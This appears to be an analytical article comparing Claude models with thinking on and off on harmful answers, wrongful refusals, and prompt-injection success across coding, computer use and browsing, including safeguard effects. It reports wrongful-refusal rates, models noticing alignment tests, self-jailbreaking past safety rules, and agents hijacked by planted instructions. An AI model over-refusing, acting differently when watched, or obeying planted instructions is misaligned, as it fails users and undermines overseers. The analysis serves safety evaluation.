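The newer Claude models' improvement is uncertain for a related reason. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its traces, while the later models considered this much more often. They may have become more careful about outsiders, or better at noticing when they are being tested.

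## Frontier models tested with thinking on and off

Most experiments on refusals have used open models that are much weaker than the ones companies now sell. The best public evidence on the stronger models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new releases. In several of its cards, Anthropic reports tests of the same model with thinking on and off, both in ordinary conversation and as an agent that writes code or uses a browser.

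Other developers have disclosed less. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included prompt injection scores but did not separate coding from browsing or show how the rates changed over repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 included only improvements over older models. Both companies have since released newer models. The matched results below are all for Claude, and models trained differently might produce different results.

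The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February. The next two come from its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. The last two come from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September. Each cell gives the error rate with thinking off, then on, so a lower second number means thinking helped. The prompt injection columns show the share of single attempts that succeeded with Anthropic's filters for planted instructions turned off.

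| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Injection, coding | Injection, computer use | Injection, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63% → 1.47% | 0.10% → 0.07% | 31.6% → 18.3% | 19.0% → 41.8% | 16.2% → 20.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.55% → 1.05% | 0.33% → 0.20% | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.43% → 0.18% | 0.74% → 0.93% | 0.7% → 0.3% | 35.4% → 28.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
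| Opus 4.6 | 0.47% → 0.26% | 0.80% → 0.56% | 0% → 0% | 20.0% → 17.8% | 0.5% → 0.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 45.3% → 12.7% | 14.4% → 12.0% | 47.3% → 50.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | – | – | 17.4% → 7.0% | 6.2% → 7.1% | 17.8% → 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | – | 0.15% → 0.30% | 4.9% → 2.3% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | – | 3.6% → 2.7% | 3.6% → 0.2% | – |

Anthropic changed its attacks and test environments between cards, so comparisons across a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column. A dash means these cards give no matched pair. Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are missing because Anthropic reports them only with thinking on.

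### Harmful and harmless requests

With thinking on, all four models in the February card gave between a third and three-fifths fewer harmful answers. Wrongful refusals also fell clearly in Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, but rose slightly in Opus 4.5, and the change in Sonnet 4.5 was within the margin of error. Thinking therefore improved how two of the four models handled both harmful and harmless requests. It did not do this for any of the open models that Ri and colleagues tested.

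The improvements are small in absolute terms. In Opus 4.6, thinking prevented about 21 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests and 24 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. Because recent models got almost all of these prompts right, Anthropic also generated 140,000 harder ones in English. The harmful requests were worded to hide their purpose, while the harmless ones included elaborate justifications. In one harmless request, a medical student describes a hospital placement, a supervisor and an upcoming presentation at length, then asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused, partly because the detailed background looked like an attempt to seem legitimate.

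| Model, harder prompts | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% → 1.65% | 11.69% → 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% → 1.81% | 7.15% → 4.87% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.87% → 0.58% | 0.95% → 0.71% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.89% → 0.75% | 0.06% → 0.02% |

Thinking reduced wrongful refusals in every model in this section. In Sonnet 4.5 it more than halved them, with no measurable rise in harmful answers, which is hard to explain if thinking just makes models more cautious. Both Opus models gave fewer wrongful refusals and fewer harmful answers. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, gave nearly twice as many harmful answers with thinking on, much like the Qwen3 models that became more compliant with thinking on.

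The later cards cannot show whether this benefit lasted, because in June Anthropic began averaging the results with thinking on and off for models that allow both. Averaging makes the headline figures easier to compare but hides the effect of thinking.

Keeping thinking on all the time has not eliminated harmful answers. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5, although it refused no harmless requests. Much of its shortfall against other recent models came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but explained in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic says it deliberately grades such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

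### Planted instructions

Thinking helped most consistently in coding. Anthropic's coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade learns to plant instructions by practicing on earlier Claude models. Thinking lowered its success rate against five of seven models. Of the other two, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack with thinking on or off, and Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with thinking on.

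Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with thinking on, but the difference is between about 12 and 24 successes in 8,000 attempts, so it means little. Anthropic then ran a stronger version of Shade, and this time thinking helped Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with thinking off and 19.5% with it on. Thinking had helped Opus 5 slightly against the first attacker, but it hurt slightly against the stronger one, with attacks succeeding 84.9% of the time with thinking off and 90.9% with it on. For both models, the effect of thinking depended on the attacker, so testing with a single attacker isn't enough to measure it.

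In computer use, where the model reads a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, thinking also helped five of the seven models, but Sonnet 4.5's rate more than doubled. With thinking on, Opus 4.8 gave way in slightly more attempts but in fewer scenarios (7 of 14 instead of 9).

Opus 5 shows the largest improvement in the table, with successful attacks falling from 100 to 5 in 2,800 attempts when thinking was on. But the 100 successes came from only four scenarios. With thinking on, no attacks succeeded in three of them, and fewer succeeded in the fourth. With only 14 scenarios in the test, the drop could easily be luck.

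Thinking looks harmful in browsing, where attacks succeeded more often with thinking on in four of the five models. Press coverage of Opus 4.8 reported that, without safeguards, attackers hijacked its browser agent in 31.5% of attempts. That figure is with thinking on, and Anthropic's table gives 17.8% with thinking off. Thinking also raised the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 60 to 81 of 129, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce.

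The other browsing results are much weaker. Attackers beat Sonnet 4.6 in 99 scenarios with thinking off and 98 with it on, although their success rate per attempt rose slightly. Opus 4.6 was the only model that improved with thinking on, from 11 vulnerable scenarios out of 389 to 8. Opus 4.8 is therefore the one clear case of harm, though older models tended in the same direction.

Opus 4.6 also did worse with thinking on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, in which attackers got 100 attempts at each of 19 scenarios. They succeeded 21.7% of the time with thinking on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic wrote that thinking had made previous Claude models more robust, but its own browsing results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 don't support so general a statement. The company was still investigating the result, though it was limited by not being able to see the scenarios or the model's responses. The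 6.9-point gap is equivalent to little more than one of the 19 scenarios, so it may be due to chance.

In coding, the benefit of thinking in percentage points necessarily shrinks as models become more robust, because an attack success rate of 0.7% cannot fall by 10 points. The proportion of successful attacks that thinking prevented shows no clear trend. It was 42% for Sonnet 4.5, 57% for Opus 4.5, 60% for Opus 4.8 and 72% for Sonnet 4.6, though Shade had practiced on Sonnet 4.6. The gap between Sonnet 5's results with and without thinking was negligible until a stronger attack was used, so a small gap doesn't show that a robust model no longer needs to think.

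### Many attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that gives the chance of a leak in a long trace.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
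| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |

An attacker can easily make 1,000 prompt injection attempts by sending one email to 1,000 inboxes that agents read. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, the attacker could expect to hijack about one agent.

Single-attempt rates can also hide real differences between models. On the 19-scenario benchmark, Anthropic reports a first-attempt rate of 0.1% for each of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, all with thinking on. After 100 attempts, the rates were 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%, respectively.

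Real attempts are not independent, however. In coding, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.7% of the time with thinking off and 0.3% with it on. The formula predicts that 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 75% and 45% of scenarios, but Anthropic measured 17.5% and 10.0%. The successes must have clustered in a few weak scenarios, while every attempt failed in most others. The risk to a company using the model therefore depends heavily on whether its application resembles one of the weak scenarios.

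Thinking slows an attacker down, which is useful mainly if someone is watching for repeated attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 99 tries for an even chance of success if each had a 0.7% chance of working, and about 231 if each had a 0.3% chance. Similarly, OpenAI's red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest. In computer use, where attacks on Opus 4.6 were far more successful to begin with, the benefit nearly disappeared after 200 attempts. By then, attacks had succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios with thinking off and 78.6% with it on, a difference of one of the 14 scenarios.

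### Why a thinking agent might be easier to hijack

Anthropic's June card does not explain why Opus 4.8 did worse in the browser with thinking on. Anthropic counted successes only among the injections that the model had seen, so the main reason cannot be that a thinking agent works longer, opens more pages and runs into more planted instructions. But thinking could still have an effect after the agent reads a malicious page, because an agent that keeps working has more chances to act on what it read.

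The agent's skill may also affect the results. A program checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's instruction, so an agent that tries to obey but clicks the wrong button counts as safe. Thinking could make a deceived agent better at doing what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues suggested the same explanation for some of their arithmetic results.

The choice of attacks is a third possible cause. Attackers keep what works, so if they developed their browser attacks against models with thinking on, the attacks might work best in that setting. Anthropic could test these explanations by replaying the moment when an agent reads a malicious page, with thinking on in half the replays and off in the rest. It used replays of this kind to investigate the break-ins by its own models. Comparing the agents' first actions after that moment would remove most of the effect of working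 for longer, and reading the failed attacks would show whether the agent had ignored the attacker's instruction or tried to follow it and failed.

Even a clean comparison of thinking on and off is weak evidence about longer reasoning, because it tests only whether a model may think, not how much. If a little thinking helped and a lot did harm, the two effects could cancel out and the comparison would show no difference. Tests at several effort levels would reveal this, but the prompt injection tables in these three cards include no such tests. The September browsing test used only high effort.

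Anthropic disclosed in September that some earlier results for its Claude 5 models were mislabelled. Gray Swan meant to run the coding and computer-use tests without thinking, but a change to the default settings turned thinking on unless the tester specified otherwise, so both sides of those comparisons used thinking. The table's figures for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are corrected, but older cards and articles about these models may still show a misleadingly small difference between thinking on and off.

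### Filters and substitute models

Most customers use these models with added safeguards. Anthropic's products scan web pages and other material for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The table shows how this scanning affected the June browsing results, again with thinking off and then on.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards then in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 17.8% → 31.5% | 0% → 0.5% | 0.08% → 0.08% |
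| Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% → 50.7% | 10.9% → 24.7% | 0.39% → 1.16% |

For Opus 4.8, the safeguards reduced the gap between thinking on and off from nearly 14 points to half a point, and then to zero. Someone who saw only the results with safeguards would conclude that thinking made no difference, but a developer who builds an agent without them faces the full gap. Turning thinking off would have prevented fewer than half of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8, while the updated safeguards prevented nearly all of them.

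On Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, the older safeguards stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With thinking on they stopped only half, so they widened the gap between the two settings from 3 points to 14. In February Anthropic described its safeguards as mostly classifiers that detect a likely attack and alert the model, which takes the alert into account in its response. Thinking may let the model reason its way out of heeding the alert, as the self-jailbreaking models did with their own safety rules. This is only a guess, and reading the traces would be a good way to check it.

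Reports of near-perfect safety usually describe the whole product, including its safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. In the September test, which used 110 scenarios and different attacks, 2.1% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, spread over seven scenarios. With the full safeguards, which also block dangerous actions, the rate was again zero. Anthropic ran that test only with thinking on, so it cannot show whether the harm seen in Opus 4.8 has disappeared.

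A system prompt can also affect how safely a model handles ordinary requests. The one Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 in its consumer app cut harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. That is a larger change than thinking produced in any of the four models in the February card.

Safeguards can also change which model answers a test's requests. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as involving hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, so the published attack success rate of 9.3% mostly describes Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 that it answered in the test with the stronger attacker.

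The same substitution makes the coding comparison for Opus 5 unreliable, because Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the answers in the first test. The fall from 3.6% to 2.7% may reflect the older model's behavior as much as the newer one's. Sonnet 5's results in that test are easier to interpret, because no other model answered in its place.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, show how large the distortion can be. In June, with no substitution, Shade's attacks on Mythos 5 in coding succeeded 0.45% of the time. In September, in a very similar test, they succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 giving 99% of the answers. A safeguard meant to prevent help with hacking had left users more exposed to prompt injection. Fable 5.1 had a perfect record on the requests it answered itself, but that record may overstate its resistance to attacks because the classifier had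 already removed the requests that looked most like hacking.
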